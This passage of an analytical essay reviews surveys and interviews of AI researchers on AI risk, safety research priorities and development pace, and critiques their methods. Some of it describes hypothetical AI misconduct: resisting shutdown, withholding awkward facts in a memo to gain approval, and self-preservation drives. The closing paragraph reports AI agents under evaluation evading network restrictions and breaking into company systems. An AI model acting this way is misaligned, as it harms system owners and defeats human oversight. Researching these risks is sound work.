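Here "ambivalent" describes people with strong opinions about both AI's benefits and its risks, not people who are undecided. They were the largest group among the scientists, about twice the size of the positive group. A single question on whether AI's benefits exceed its risks would not identify them, because they could give any answer. UCL asked such a question, and 87% of researchers said that the benefits outweighed the risks or balanced them, while 9% said that the risks were greater. In a British government survey in 2023, the corresponding shares of the public were 57% and 28%. Bao and colleagues' result suggests that many of the researchers UCL surveyed see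 serious risks but still think the benefits are worth having, although the UCL figure alone might suggest that they have little concern about risk.

People who hold this position have a natural reason to support safety research. Someone who expects little from AI can reduce its risks by doing without it, but someone who expects a lot wants the benefits and needs another way to reduce the risks. The Pew Research Center found a similar combination of views among 1,013 people it classed as AI experts. O'Donovan and colleagues report that these experts were more optimistic about AI than the public was, but shared the public's wish for more regulation.

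The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which runs one of the top venues, asked researchers more directly to choose between caution and ambition. Its survey for a 2025 panel on the future of AI research had 475 respondents. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 77% prioritized designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, while 23% prioritized pursuing AGI directly.

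This majority is slightly larger than ESPAI's, but it is a different finding. The AAAI respondents were choosing between two aims for the design of AI, and the first was an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, which few engineers would oppose. A company researcher who tests each product carefully but never reads a safety paper could sincerely choose it. The answers also include no comparison with the present, so they don't show whether respondents thought the field was already cautious enough.

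Another AAAI result may be more relevant to their willingness to work on alignment. Of the same respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current AI approaches (training the same kinds of model with more data and computing power) was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. People who believe AGI will need quite different methods have a reason to doubt that alignment experiments on today's models will apply to it. Such doubts could help explain why ESPAI respondents rated Russell's problem higher for importance than for the value of working on it today. Models have improved a great deal since the AAAI survey, so the share of researchers who doubt that scaling will produce AGI may well have fallen.

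Specialists in AI risk give graver answers than any of these groups. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) describes a survey of 272 such experts from industry, academia, government and the community, which the university ran with the research group MIT FutureTech. They judged AI a severe threat to national security, the financial sector and information technology. People who consider a danger negligible seldom make a career of studying it, so the survey shows how serious specialists think the threat is but very little about mainstream opinion. The specialists may well be right, and they have surely thought about the threat for longer than most NeurIPS authors.

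### How fast AI should develop

Hardly anyone in the UCL survey named the pace of AI as their greatest worry. About sixty people wrote that development was too fast, and about forty feared that it would stall. Most researchers do have a view on pace when asked about it directly, and they are divided.

In the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues asked respondents what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Of those surveyed, 35% chose progress slower than the current speed, 39% chose faster progress, and the remaining quarter or so chose the current speed. Although no majority favored slowing down, 70% wanted more safety research.

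Together, the two results imply that at least 35% of respondents wanted more safety research without wanting slower progress. Even if all of the 35% who preferred slower progress were among the 70% who wanted more safety research, the other half of that 70% would still have preferred the current speed or a faster one. Sampling error could shift this minimum by a few points, but support for safety research in 2023 clearly extended far beyond the people who wanted AI to slow down.

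Researchers could hold both views for several reasons. One may expect faster progress to bring better medicines soon and want the safety work to keep up with it. Another may think that alignment researchers learn most from the most capable models, which somebody has to build first. Self-interest could also play a part, since slower progress in AI would slow a mainstream researcher's own field and perhaps reduce jobs and grants, while more safety research need not do either. ESPAI's published totals cannot show how common each reason was.

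The UCL team asked how far people agreed that "AI should be developed as quickly as possible". Tech Brew (2025) reports that four in ten respondents disagreed and 29% agreed, which leaves about three in ten who took neither side. Disagreeing is a weaker position than wanting AI to slow down. Someone could disagree because they were content with the present speed, or because they wanted slightly faster progress but thought "as quickly as possible" would mean cutting corners. The four in ten are therefore not evidence that the share wanting slower progress has risen from ESPAI's 35%. The 29% who agreed are fewer than the 39% who chose faster progress in ESPAI, as one would expect with a more extreme statement.

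Researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were considerably more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. They were also more likely to worry about existential risk and alignment, though only 5% of them did, and those may not be the ones who favoured speed. Believing that very powerful AI is coming does not by itself make a researcher cautious. It may equally lead them to want it sooner, or to see no point in delay.

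In the survey that Sandle reported this November, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development, which means work on the most capable models, which only a few companies can afford to build. That is higher than the 35% who favoured slower progress in the 2023 ESPAI, but ESPAI asked about AI progress as a whole, and the difference could matter a good deal. Somebody who works on medical imaging might want work on the largest language models to slow down while hoping for quicker progress in their own area, and would then count towards the 2026 majority but not towards the 35%.

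Opinion may well have become more cautious in those three years. But the gap between 35% and more than half could also come from the question's narrower subject, a different group of respondents, or a difference in who chose to reply, and the headline result is not enough to tell which. Sandle presents the survey as a sign that unease about the pace of AI has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners. In 2023, though, more than a third of ESPAI's respondents already preferred slower progress towards smarter machines, and few of them can have been campaigners, since only about one in ten had thought a great deal about the impact of such machines.

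## How far the survey figures can be trusted

About 85% of the people AI Impacts invited to its 2023 survey did not respond, so true support for giving safety research more priority could be far from the 70% the survey found.

In ESPAI 2023, 15% of the invited authors answered, and 70% of those who answered wanted more safety research. These supporters make up 10.5% of everyone invited. Support among all the invited authors could therefore be anywhere from 10.5%, if none of the others wanted more safety research, to 95.5%, if all of them did.

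Hardly anyone would defend either extreme. For an even split to show up as a 70% majority, supporters would have had to answer at a rate of 21% and other researchers at 9%, making supporters 2.3 times as likely to answer. The table repeats the calculation for other ratios by dividing the odds of support among respondents (70 to 30) by each ratio.

| Supporters' chance of answering, relative to other researchers | True support if 70% of respondents are in favour |
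|---|---|
| Two thirds as high | 78% |
| Equal | 70% |
| 1.5 times as high | 61% |
| 2 times as high | 54% |
| 2.3 times as high | 50% |
| 3 times as high | 44% |

The UCL survey had a lower response rate than the AI Impacts survey. The UCL paper reports 7.6%, which counts surveys started, while AI Impacts compares its own 15% with a UCL rate of 4%, which matches the number of responses analysed. A fair comparison would count responses at the same stage in both surveys.

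| Stage | ESPAI 2023 | UCL 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 18,459 | 99,516 |
| Opened or started | 3,270 (17.7%) | 7,595 (7.6%) |
| Finished | 2,650 (14.4%) | 5,318 (5.3%) |
| Counted in the results | 2,778 (15.0%) | 4,260 (4.3%) |

ESPAI's total for people invited leaves out 1,607 addresses that failed, while UCL's includes everyone on the mailing list. If 8% of UCL's messages also failed, its completion rate was 5.8%, and ESPAI's was still about two and a half times as high. Only 3.7% of the people UCL invited answered the question about their greatest worry, so the share of all those invited who would name existential risk could be anywhere from 0.1% to 96%, depending on how the rest would have answered.

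Low response rates are normal in this kind of research. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI professionals, got answers from 10% of 1,090 people. Grace and colleagues cite an older analysis that found a median rate of 26% across 199 surveys but predicted about 10% for mailing lists of over 20,000 people. The bias can still be large when the rate is normal, because it depends on why people don't respond. The problem may also be growing. In AI Impacts' 2024 wave, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, at most about 8% of those invited can have taken part, since invitations went to tens of thousands of people.

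### Evidence on who stayed away

The 2023 invitation did not mention risk, which made it harder for people to avoid the survey because of its subject. However, it named the organisers and linked to earlier waves, so a curious recipient could have found out. In 2022 Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, tried invitations with different logos, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for warning that AI could cause extinction. All the combinations drew response rates of 8% to 9% before reminders. Grace says this was not a careful experiment, because she was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time. Similar rates also don't prove that the same kinds of people replied, because a logo could attract worried researchers and put off as many sceptics.

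The $50 payment should make the figures more reliable, since it gives people with no interest in AI risk a reason to answer. It may also have encouraged them to finish. In 2023, 492 people opened the questionnaire without answering anything, and another 128 left before finishing. Even if all 620 would have opposed giving safety research more priority, 57% of everyone who opened the questionnaire would still have been in favour.

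Many more participants dropped out of the 2022 wave, which only 536 of 738 (73%) finished. If everyone who left would have opposed giving safety research more priority, support that year would have been 49%, the same as in 2016, and dropout would explain the whole rise. This is very unlikely, because support was 70% in 2023, when 95% finished and dropout could have added only a few points to the result.

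Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on random samples of 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. Researchers in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the overall rate, and people in Asia responded at 84% of it.

Such gaps distort the total only if the groups also disagree. The error is roughly the gap in a group's share multiplied by the gap in its opinion. Women are about a tenth of this population. If they made up 10% of the people invited and 6.6% of respondents, and their support differed from men's by 20 points, the total would be off by about 0.7 points. The shortage of industry researchers could matter more. If they were 25% of the people invited and 15% of respondents, a 20-point difference between them and other researchers would move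 the total by 2 points. Grace and colleagues have not published answers to the priority question by employer, so the size of that error is unknown.

Researchers who work on AI safety were probably more likely to respond. AI Impacts reports that a few people wrote to check that safety-minded colleagues had received an invitation. But nearly all the safety researchers who responded were presumably among the 10.3% of respondents who had thought a great deal about the impact of smarter-than-human machines. Even if everyone in that group wanted more safety research, about 67% of the remaining respondents would still have to want it to produce the survey's overall result, so the group cannot account for the majority.

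AI Impacts makes a related check on its risk estimates. Among respondents who had thought little or very little about the subject, the median probability of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. People who have thought little about a topic are unlikely to have joined a survey because of it. This is a good argument for trusting the risk estimates, but it doesn't extend to the question about the priority of safety research, because a person can put the risk at 5% and still be content with the present amount of research. The same check would be easy to run on the priority question with the public data.

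The published breakdown by amount of thought also needs correcting. In one table in the journal article, 71% of the people who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance. In another, the median for people who had thought more is 5%. If the two tables describe the same group, they can't both be right, because a median of 5% means that at least half the group answered 5% or less.

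Other researchers declined the survey because they wanted to prevent what they expected such research to lead to, for example campaigns to slow AI down. In 2024, AI Impacts gave people who declined a link to explain why, and 2 of the 12 who used it gave this kind of reason. Grace suggests that about 10% of non-respondents might have such reasons, though she thinks it unlikely. If 10% did, and all of them opposed more safety research while the other non-respondents resembled respondents, true support in 2023 would be 64%.

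Together, these checks make a real majority in 2023 very likely. A true figure between 60% and 75% seems reasonable, but that range is a judgement, because nobody has obtained answers from a random sample of the 85% who did not respond.

The rise in support since 2016 is more trustworthy than the level of support. If supporters were always 1.5 times as likely to answer as other researchers, true support rose from 39% in 2016 to 59% in 2022, an increase of about 20 points, close to the published one. If opinion had not changed, the over-representation of supporters would have had to become 2.2 times as strong in six years to produce that increase. Publicity for the first wave may have strengthened it somewhat, but a change that large is very unlikely.

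### The dispute over probabilities and sponsors

O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL object to the questions themselves. In the ESPAI surveys, they say, an organisation focused on existential risk treats researchers as experts with privileged knowledge of the future and asks them to put probabilities on outcomes such as extinction. They argue that this shows very little of how uncertain and divided researchers are, and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk.

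In ESPAI's own experiments, forecasts changed with the wording of the question. AI Impacts asked some respondents how many years it would take to reach a given chance of human-level AI, and others what the chance was by a given year. With the first wording, the forecast was a 50% chance within 17 years; with the second, it was 34 years. Grace and colleagues also cite a study by Ezra Karger and others in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI fell by a factor of almost a million when, before answering, they saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of death by lightning.

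Grace replies that a researcher who meant one in a million would probably have typed 0% or 1%, not 5%, and that the lightning result is so extreme that others should replicate it before anyone relies on it. She accepts that the forecasts are unreliable, but thinks they are useful for disproving the common belief that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. They can serve that fairly modest purpose even if the numbers contain a good deal of error.

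The complaint that ESPAI doesn't cover other risks is weaker. In 2023 it asked how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved, from deepfakes to economic inequality, and half of respondents saw these everyday risks before any mention of extinction. Respondents were most concerned about the spread of false information, which 86% said deserved substantial or extreme concern. The rival UCL survey got a similar result when it asked respondents to tick possible harms on a list, with disinformation among the three they chose most often.

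The priority question involves no probabilities, so the UCL objection applies to it only indirectly. The questionnaire mentions human extinction by its third page, and most respondents probably saw that before the question about safety research. Seeing it first may have made the dangers of AI seem more pressing. AI Impacts could measure this effect by putting the priority question first for a random half of respondents.

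Sponsors could influence a survey through who answers, how they answer, or which questions the organisers choose. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on AI risk, paid for ESPAI. Grace argues that money for such surveys has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please any particular funder, and that spending about $100,000 to reduce bias would be an odd way to create it. This is a better defence against a charge of dishonesty than against concerns about the choice of questions, because people who worry about extinction will naturally write more questions about it.

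The UCL team also had its own interests. *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the first report on the survey from UCL's Centre for Responsible Innovation, records funding from Britain's national research funder for the Public Voices in AI project. O'Donovan and colleagues say they began with an interest in making AI research more democratic. They may have been as pleased to find few worries about extinction as AI Impacts would be with the opposite result.

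A survey by an unconnected group would be the best test of sponsor effects. The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues found 68% support, but two of its authors, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, had also helped write the first ESPAI paper. Its agreement with ESPAI is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement from an unconnected group's survey would be.

### Objections from researchers who received the invitation

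More critics spoke up when the 2023 results made headlines. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, says he read the questions and declined to take part. Some questions required respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He thinks almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion.

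The assumption does make the risk figures conditional. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that such machines will ever exist, and a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome if they do, puts the chance of them leading to that outcome at 2.5%. The priority question contains no such assumption. Dietterich says that society should fund research to assess each risk and benefit carefully, and much of that research would arguably count as safety research under ESPAI's definition. He clearly stayed away from the survey because of his opinions, but he might well have answered "more" to the priority question.

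Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part. He objects that the questions leave out how extinction would happen, and that vague talk of it distracts from urgent present problems. Grace concedes something close to his first point. She says that respondents could have had many outcomes in mind, that some mentioned disasters other than extinction in their comments, and that a headline about "extinction" may misrepresent them. In Scientific American, she answers his second point by arguing that surveys should not cover only extinction, but that at least one should cover it.

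Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, didn't reply to the survey invitation because she generally ignores requests for work from strangers. She expects such surveys to attract junior people, who get less email. The citation figures support this, but seniority made little difference to respondents' views of the risk. Among all participants, 58% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 59% of those with 1,000 citations or more. People with over twenty years in their field were somewhat less worried, at 48%.

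Mitchell also points out that ESPAI leaves out the main AI ethics conferences. That seems the right choice for measuring mainstream machine learning opinion. Including them might have raised support for a broadly defined safety field, since many researchers who publish there study harms from AI.

The article also covers AI Impacts' links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Many in the movement regard AI as a threat to human survival. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies the movement's campaigns, says that some researchers resent its influence on the debate. Grace answers that she has written at length about the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction, and that her colleagues' beliefs vary more than outsiders think. The full questionnaire is public, so readers can judge the wording for themselves.

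### What the priority question leaves open

The survey defined safety research so broadly that two people who both chose "more" could disagree about every project a funder might propose. Even if everyone had responded, we would not know what kind of safety research the 70% wanted more of.

Another problem is that respondents compare the amount of safety research they want with the current amount, which changes. A researcher who thinks safety should get 5% of all AI research effort would have answered "more" in 2016 if she believed it got 1%, and "less" in 2023 if she believed it got 6%. As safety research grows, the same opinions should therefore produce fewer answers of "more". The share of those answers instead rose by 21 points between 2016 and 2023, so the amount of safety work researchers want may have increased by more than that rise suggests.

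However, this reasoning only works if respondents know roughly how much safety research there is, and most of them have given the subject little thought. They may also be thinking of safety's share of AI research rather than the amount. Suppose safety spending grew from $10 million to $50 million while all AI research grew from $1 billion to $10 billion. Safety would have five times the money but half the share, and a respondent could reasonably call that either a higher priority or a lower one. With no agreed baseline, the rise from 49% to 70% could reflect stronger concern or a belief that safety has fallen behind.

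Respondents also did not have to give anything up. Researchers tend to want more funding for most kinds of research, and nobody knows whether ESPAI's respondents would have supported reproducibility, theory or energy efficiency any less. If 70% wanted more of each, the result for safety would mean very little. The UCL survey gives some evidence that researchers do distinguish between causes. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked how government funding for AI should change in different areas, respondents strongly favoured healthcare and education and were much less supportive of military uses. But they rated each area separately, so they did not have to choose between areas either.

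Another UCL question, taken from a survey of the British public, comes closer to a real trade-off. It listed four statements about how far an AI system should explain its decisions, given that explanations may reduce accuracy. Researchers valued explanations less than the public did. The team would probably have missed this difference if it had asked only whether explanations were desirable.

A better priority question would state a baseline and fix the total. For example, respondents could read that a public funder spends $100 million a year on machine learning, $3 million of it on safety, and then divide next year's $100 million among alignment, defences against misuse, reliability, policy research and everything else. Marta, the invented doctoral student who answers "much more" to ESPAI, might raise the safety total to $8 million, which would mean taking $5 million from other work, possibly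 including image generation. Her answer would show how much more she wants spent on safety and on which kinds of safety work. A random half of respondents could also answer the old question, to continue the series that began in 2016.

AI Impacts could also offer larger payments to fewer people. Paying 2,778 respondents $50 each cost up to $139,000. Offering $200 each to 1,400 randomly chosen authors would cost about the same if half accepted. Grace has suggested paying some people much more than $50 to measure the remaining bias. With 700 answers, the standard error on a 70% result would be 1.7 points, up from 1.3 in 2023, but the worst-case range would shrink from 10.5%–95.5% to 35%–85%.

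## Interviews and studies of researchers who hear the arguments

Many machine learning researchers have opinions about AI risk without knowing the terms that safety researchers use for it. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, and 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. The term refers to Stuart Russell's point that capable systems would try to keep running and gain resources whatever their goals. The people least familiar with such terms were also the least concerned, and Field infers that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. If so, explaining the arguments to mainstream researchers should raise their concern and might lead some into safety work. Interviews and persuasion studies suggest that explanation changes some opinions, but they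 provide little evidence that it changes what people work on.

### What 111 experts knew and believed

Field mostly emailed NeurIPS authors, along with about 100 doctoral students and 20 LinkedIn contacts. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a Cambridge fellowship that Field was attending. Academics made up 66% of respondents, people in industry 16% and safety researchers 9%. The exact percentages fit a total of 86 people rather than 111, so the averages for industry and safety probably come from only about 14 and 8 people.

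Field asked respondents how well they knew eight terms, whereas Zhang and colleagues had asked for one overall rating of familiarity with AI safety. Four of the terms came from safety research and four from ordinary machine learning, and respondents rated each on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". A third of respondents had never heard of the alignment problem or had only heard of it, and 58% knew as little about scalable oversight. But 41% also knew as little about Markov random fields, a long-established statistical model, so specialisation explains some of the unfamiliarity with safety terms.

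Respondents also rated their agreement with nine statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives six of them.

| Statement | Agreed (all) | Average, safety | Average, academia | Average, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
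| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

Since 77% and 43% add up to 120%, at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that such risks are overstated. The two views are compatible, because an engineer may find talk of extinction exaggerated and still want colleagues to guard against smaller disasters. Agreement that safety work wastes time was low, which fits the ESPAI finding that few authors want less of it. People in industry rejected the statement most firmly, but the survey included very few of them.

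Field describes two clusters of belief. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that it will have no goals of its own, that we can switch it off, and that others overstate the risks. They also want AGI sooner. People who see AI as an uncontrollable agent expect it to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and they know more of the safety terms. Correlations between answers show that the beliefs in each cluster go together. But the correlations would look much the same if researchers were spread evenly between the two extremes, with most of them somewhere in the middle, so "two worldviews" may be too strong a description.

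Researchers who were more familiar with instrumental convergence tended to believe less strongly that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the link was weak (a correlation of −0.23). Squaring the correlation gives 0.05, so familiarity with the term would account for about 5% of the variation in the belief, even if the link were entirely causal.

Safety researchers account for part of the link, because their job involves both knowing the terms and worrying about the risks. Of the people who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% thought we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Only about 25 people knew the term that well, so the 15% is about four people. The seven or eight safety researchers' average answer was 1.29, which is too low for any of them to have agreed. If they were all among the 25, about a fifth of the other people in that group agreed,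 and the gap shrinks from 26 points to about 20.

Field also ran a small experiment. Each respondent read one of four short texts, chosen at random, and rated the nine statements again. Three were warnings: Stuart Russell's summary of the alignment problem, an older essay by Bill Joy on the dangers of new technologies, and a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth, a WIRED article on preventing malicious use, mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk and served as the baseline. Readers found Russell's text the most convincing. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but the increase could have been due to chance.

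The experiment was too small to support Field's interpretation that the two worldviews are hard to shift. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text. Comparing two groups of 22 reliably detects only differences larger than about 0.85 standard deviations, and five minutes' reading is unlikely to have an effect that large.

### Ninety-seven conversations

Field drew the nine statements from transcripts of much longer discussions. In February and March 2022, before ChatGPT was released, Vael Gates of Stanford interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each, explaining arguments for concern about advanced AI and asking what they thought. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, Gates chose 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and the other five were recommended. The invitations offered payment and did not mention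 AI safety. Few people accepted, and Gates thinks this biased the sample towards friendly people.

About three quarters of the interviewees had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Gates presented them with two arguments, using the example of an AI that runs a company. The alignment argument, essentially Russell's, was that such a system will fail to pursue exactly what its designers intended. The incentives argument was that the system will resist being shut down or held back. For instance, if it needs a person's approval for a plan, it might write a memo that leaves out awkward facts.

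At some point in the conversation, 55 people called the alignment argument valid and 58 called it invalid, so at least 18 of the 95 who responded said both. Many objectors expected normal AI development to solve the problem, or thought testing would catch failures before release. Others said that designers would not choose such a dangerous objective, that perfect alignment is unnecessary, or that people have alignment problems too and society copes. The usual replies to the argument about incentives were that designers would avoid creating the incentive and that humans or other AI systems would monitor the AI. Seventeen people said they worried more about misuse, which also topped the UCL team's list two years later.

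The researchers who raise these objections understand the argument. Most accept that a badly specified objective could do harm, but they predict that engineers will deal with it. Someone could read a lot of alignment research and still make that prediction.

Prior knowledge made little difference to whether people accepted the alignment argument. Of the people who had never heard of AI alignment, 30 (about 54%) called the argument valid, compared with about 63% of those who had heard of it, a gap smaller than its standard error. *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (Gates, 2022) reports a weak but fairly consistent overall link between having heard of the subject and accepting the arguments. People at higher-ranked universities were also more likely to accept both arguments, though this is one of many correlations Gates examined.

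Gates also asked 55 people whether they would work on alignment. Three already did, 13 were interested, 35 said no, and four gave answers that fit none of these categories. Almost all of the 13 said they would first need more knowledge, a more specific research question or some incentive. Those who said no mostly had other priorities and skills, or wanted to see examples of the problem in current systems.

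Researchers who called the alignment argument valid were about as likely to be interested in working on alignment, or already doing so, as those who did not (12 of 37, or 32%, compared with 4 of 13, or 31%). Gates seldom asked people who dismissed the arguments about their interest in the work, so the 13 may have been unusually open-minded sceptics, and a fuller sample would probably show some difference. Even so, about two thirds of those who found the argument valid did not want to work on the problem.

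Gates concludes that researchers understood the question to be whether they were free to take on an alignment project close to their current work. If so, concrete technical problems should recruit more people than philosophical arguments do. Consistent with this, a pilot study by Gates and Collin Burns showed introductory safety readings to 28 randomly chosen conference authors, who preferred technical pieces written for a machine learning audience.

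Five or six months after the interviews, Gates wrote to 86 of the participants, and 82 replied. Of those, 42 (51%) said that the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said that it had led them to do something new at work. Participants who had accepted the alignment argument were less likely to report a lasting effect (45%) than the rest (about 60%), so a lasting effect does not necessarily mean that they had come to agree. There was no comparison group, and people who have enjoyed a long conversation may overstate its influence.

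None of the 12 who did something new had expressed interest in alignment work. Seven had said they weren't interested, and Gates had no answer on record from the other five. Of the 13 who were interested, 11 replied to the follow-up, and none had done anything new. Chance could explain this, since if each had a 15% chance of doing something new, all 11 would report nothing about one time in six. Still, the results don't support using stated interest to predict behaviour.

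### Later audiences

More recent interviews cover a narrower risk, that AI systems will take over AI research and improve themselves faster than people can follow. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Of these, 20 (80%) called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The team had invited 182 people, found through papers and workshops on the subject, recommendations from other participants, and contacts from a training programme for alignment researchers. Because those interviewed already had some connection with the topic, the 80% figure is not an estimate of opinion at NeurIPS.

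All the participants from leading AI companies told Field and colleagues that their coworkers regularly discussed self-improving AI and that the company encouraged it. Academics had often given the idea little thought, and some described it as a risky subject to raise. Several company researchers said that watching models improve from inside the company had persuaded them. Others noted that firm believers tend to leave universities for these companies. Field and colleagues cannot separate these two effects because they interviewed each person only once. Two earlier interview studies that they cite, with eight and five researchers, mainly covered obstacles to automation and how soon it might come.

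Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, polled people before and after a Harvard book talk in March 2026 and matched 89 of about 180 attendees across the two polls. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and then answered counterarguments from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, if companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from about 50% to about 70%. Most people did not change their estimates, but 29 raised them and 6 lowered them. Of the 15 who had known little about the subject, 9 raised their estimates. None of the 10 self-described experts did, and 2 lowered theirs. The audience was very different from the researchers ESPAI surveys. Only 8 of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers,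 half worked outside academia, 13 were retired, and all had chosen to attend a talk on this book. Their median before the talk was ten times the 5% that ESPAI found in 2023, though the ESPAI question did not ask people to assume unimpeded development. Soares also co-wrote the study, and attendees answered the second poll right after hearing him, when some may have felt pressure to agree.

### Whether knowledge leads to concern

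The link between familiarity and concern has several possible explanations. Researchers may worry little because they have never heard the arguments, or people who already worry may seek the arguments out. Another factor, such as working at a leading AI company, could also produce both familiarity and concern.

The Harvard result supports the view that hearing the arguments matters, at least for newcomers and over an hour. Before the talk, however, people who knew more about AI risk did not give higher estimates than people who knew less. This is only weak evidence against the idea that unfamiliarity causes low concern, because newcomers who attend such a lecture are probably more worried than those who don't.

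People who know the arguments well can still disagree widely about the risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2024) describes eight weeks of discussion between 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of whom were forecasters with strong records. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on it, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The two groups disagreed about how fast the world usually changes and how far to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. Many sceptics said they would respond more to demonstrations of dangerous capabilities.

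*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from an earlier tournament, in which four months of discussion between specialists and forecasters barely changed either side's views. Unfamiliarity cannot be the whole explanation if well-informed people's estimates differ by a factor of more than a hundred. But the institute had picked its 22 participants because they disagreed strongly, and people with settled views are the hardest to persuade. A vision researcher who has never thought about the subject may be much easier to persuade.

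Unfamiliarity with the arguments probably explains some of the low concern among mainstream researchers, but not most of it. It explains even less of their reluctance to work on safety, since many of Gates's interviewees accepted the argument but still declined to do that work.

A larger randomised trial could settle how much exposure matters. Organisers would recruit conference authors without mentioning safety, record what they know and believe, and randomly assign them several hours of either alignment material or equally technical material on another subject. A third group, also chosen at random, would pick between the two, which would show whether people who are already concerned seek out the arguments. Six months later, a different team would ask for everyone's opinions, to make merely polite answers less likely. Detecting a rise from 70% to 80% in support for more safety research would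 take about 290 people in each of the two assigned groups, or 580 in total, nearly seven times as many as finished Field's reading experiment. The organisers could then follow participants' publications for a few years to see whether those who had studied alignment wrote more about it.

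## What changed after prominent researchers endorsed AI risk concerns

Vael Gates was a stranger to the researchers and had an hour to persuade each of them. In the spring of 2023, some of the most admired people in machine learning began to make much the same case in public. A researcher who discounts the argument from an outsider might take it seriously from Geoffrey Hinton, so the survey findings from before and after that spring are worth comparing.

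### The endorsements, 2023 to 2026

Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks, the technique behind nearly all current AI. In an open letter published on 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group concerned with extreme risks, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for six months. Bengio signed the letter. Hinton did not, but on 1 May he announced that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He said he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did.

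On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

Governments then gave AI safety official standing. After a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, Bengio became chair of an international scientific report on the subject. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and a second in February 2026. Bengio, Hinton and 23 co-authors also argued in *Science* in May 2024 that large technology companies and public funders should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

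In 2026 many of the warnings came from inside the companies. *AI researchers urge international safeguards* (Hsiao, 2026) reported in July that more than 1,100 employees and executives of leading AI companies wanted an international framework that could deliberately slow frontier AI if its risks outpaced human oversight. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September. He said the company was racing towards superintelligence because it believed it was the only responsible laboratory, according to *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (Chivers, 2026).

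Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) report in *Who Can Say No?* that Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, wrote that the industry must improve its most capable models more slowly, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. They also report that Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods, put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. These statements followed a serious incident between May and July, in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI got around network restrictions and broke into parts of the company's own systems and those of Hugging Face, with no human directing the individual steps.

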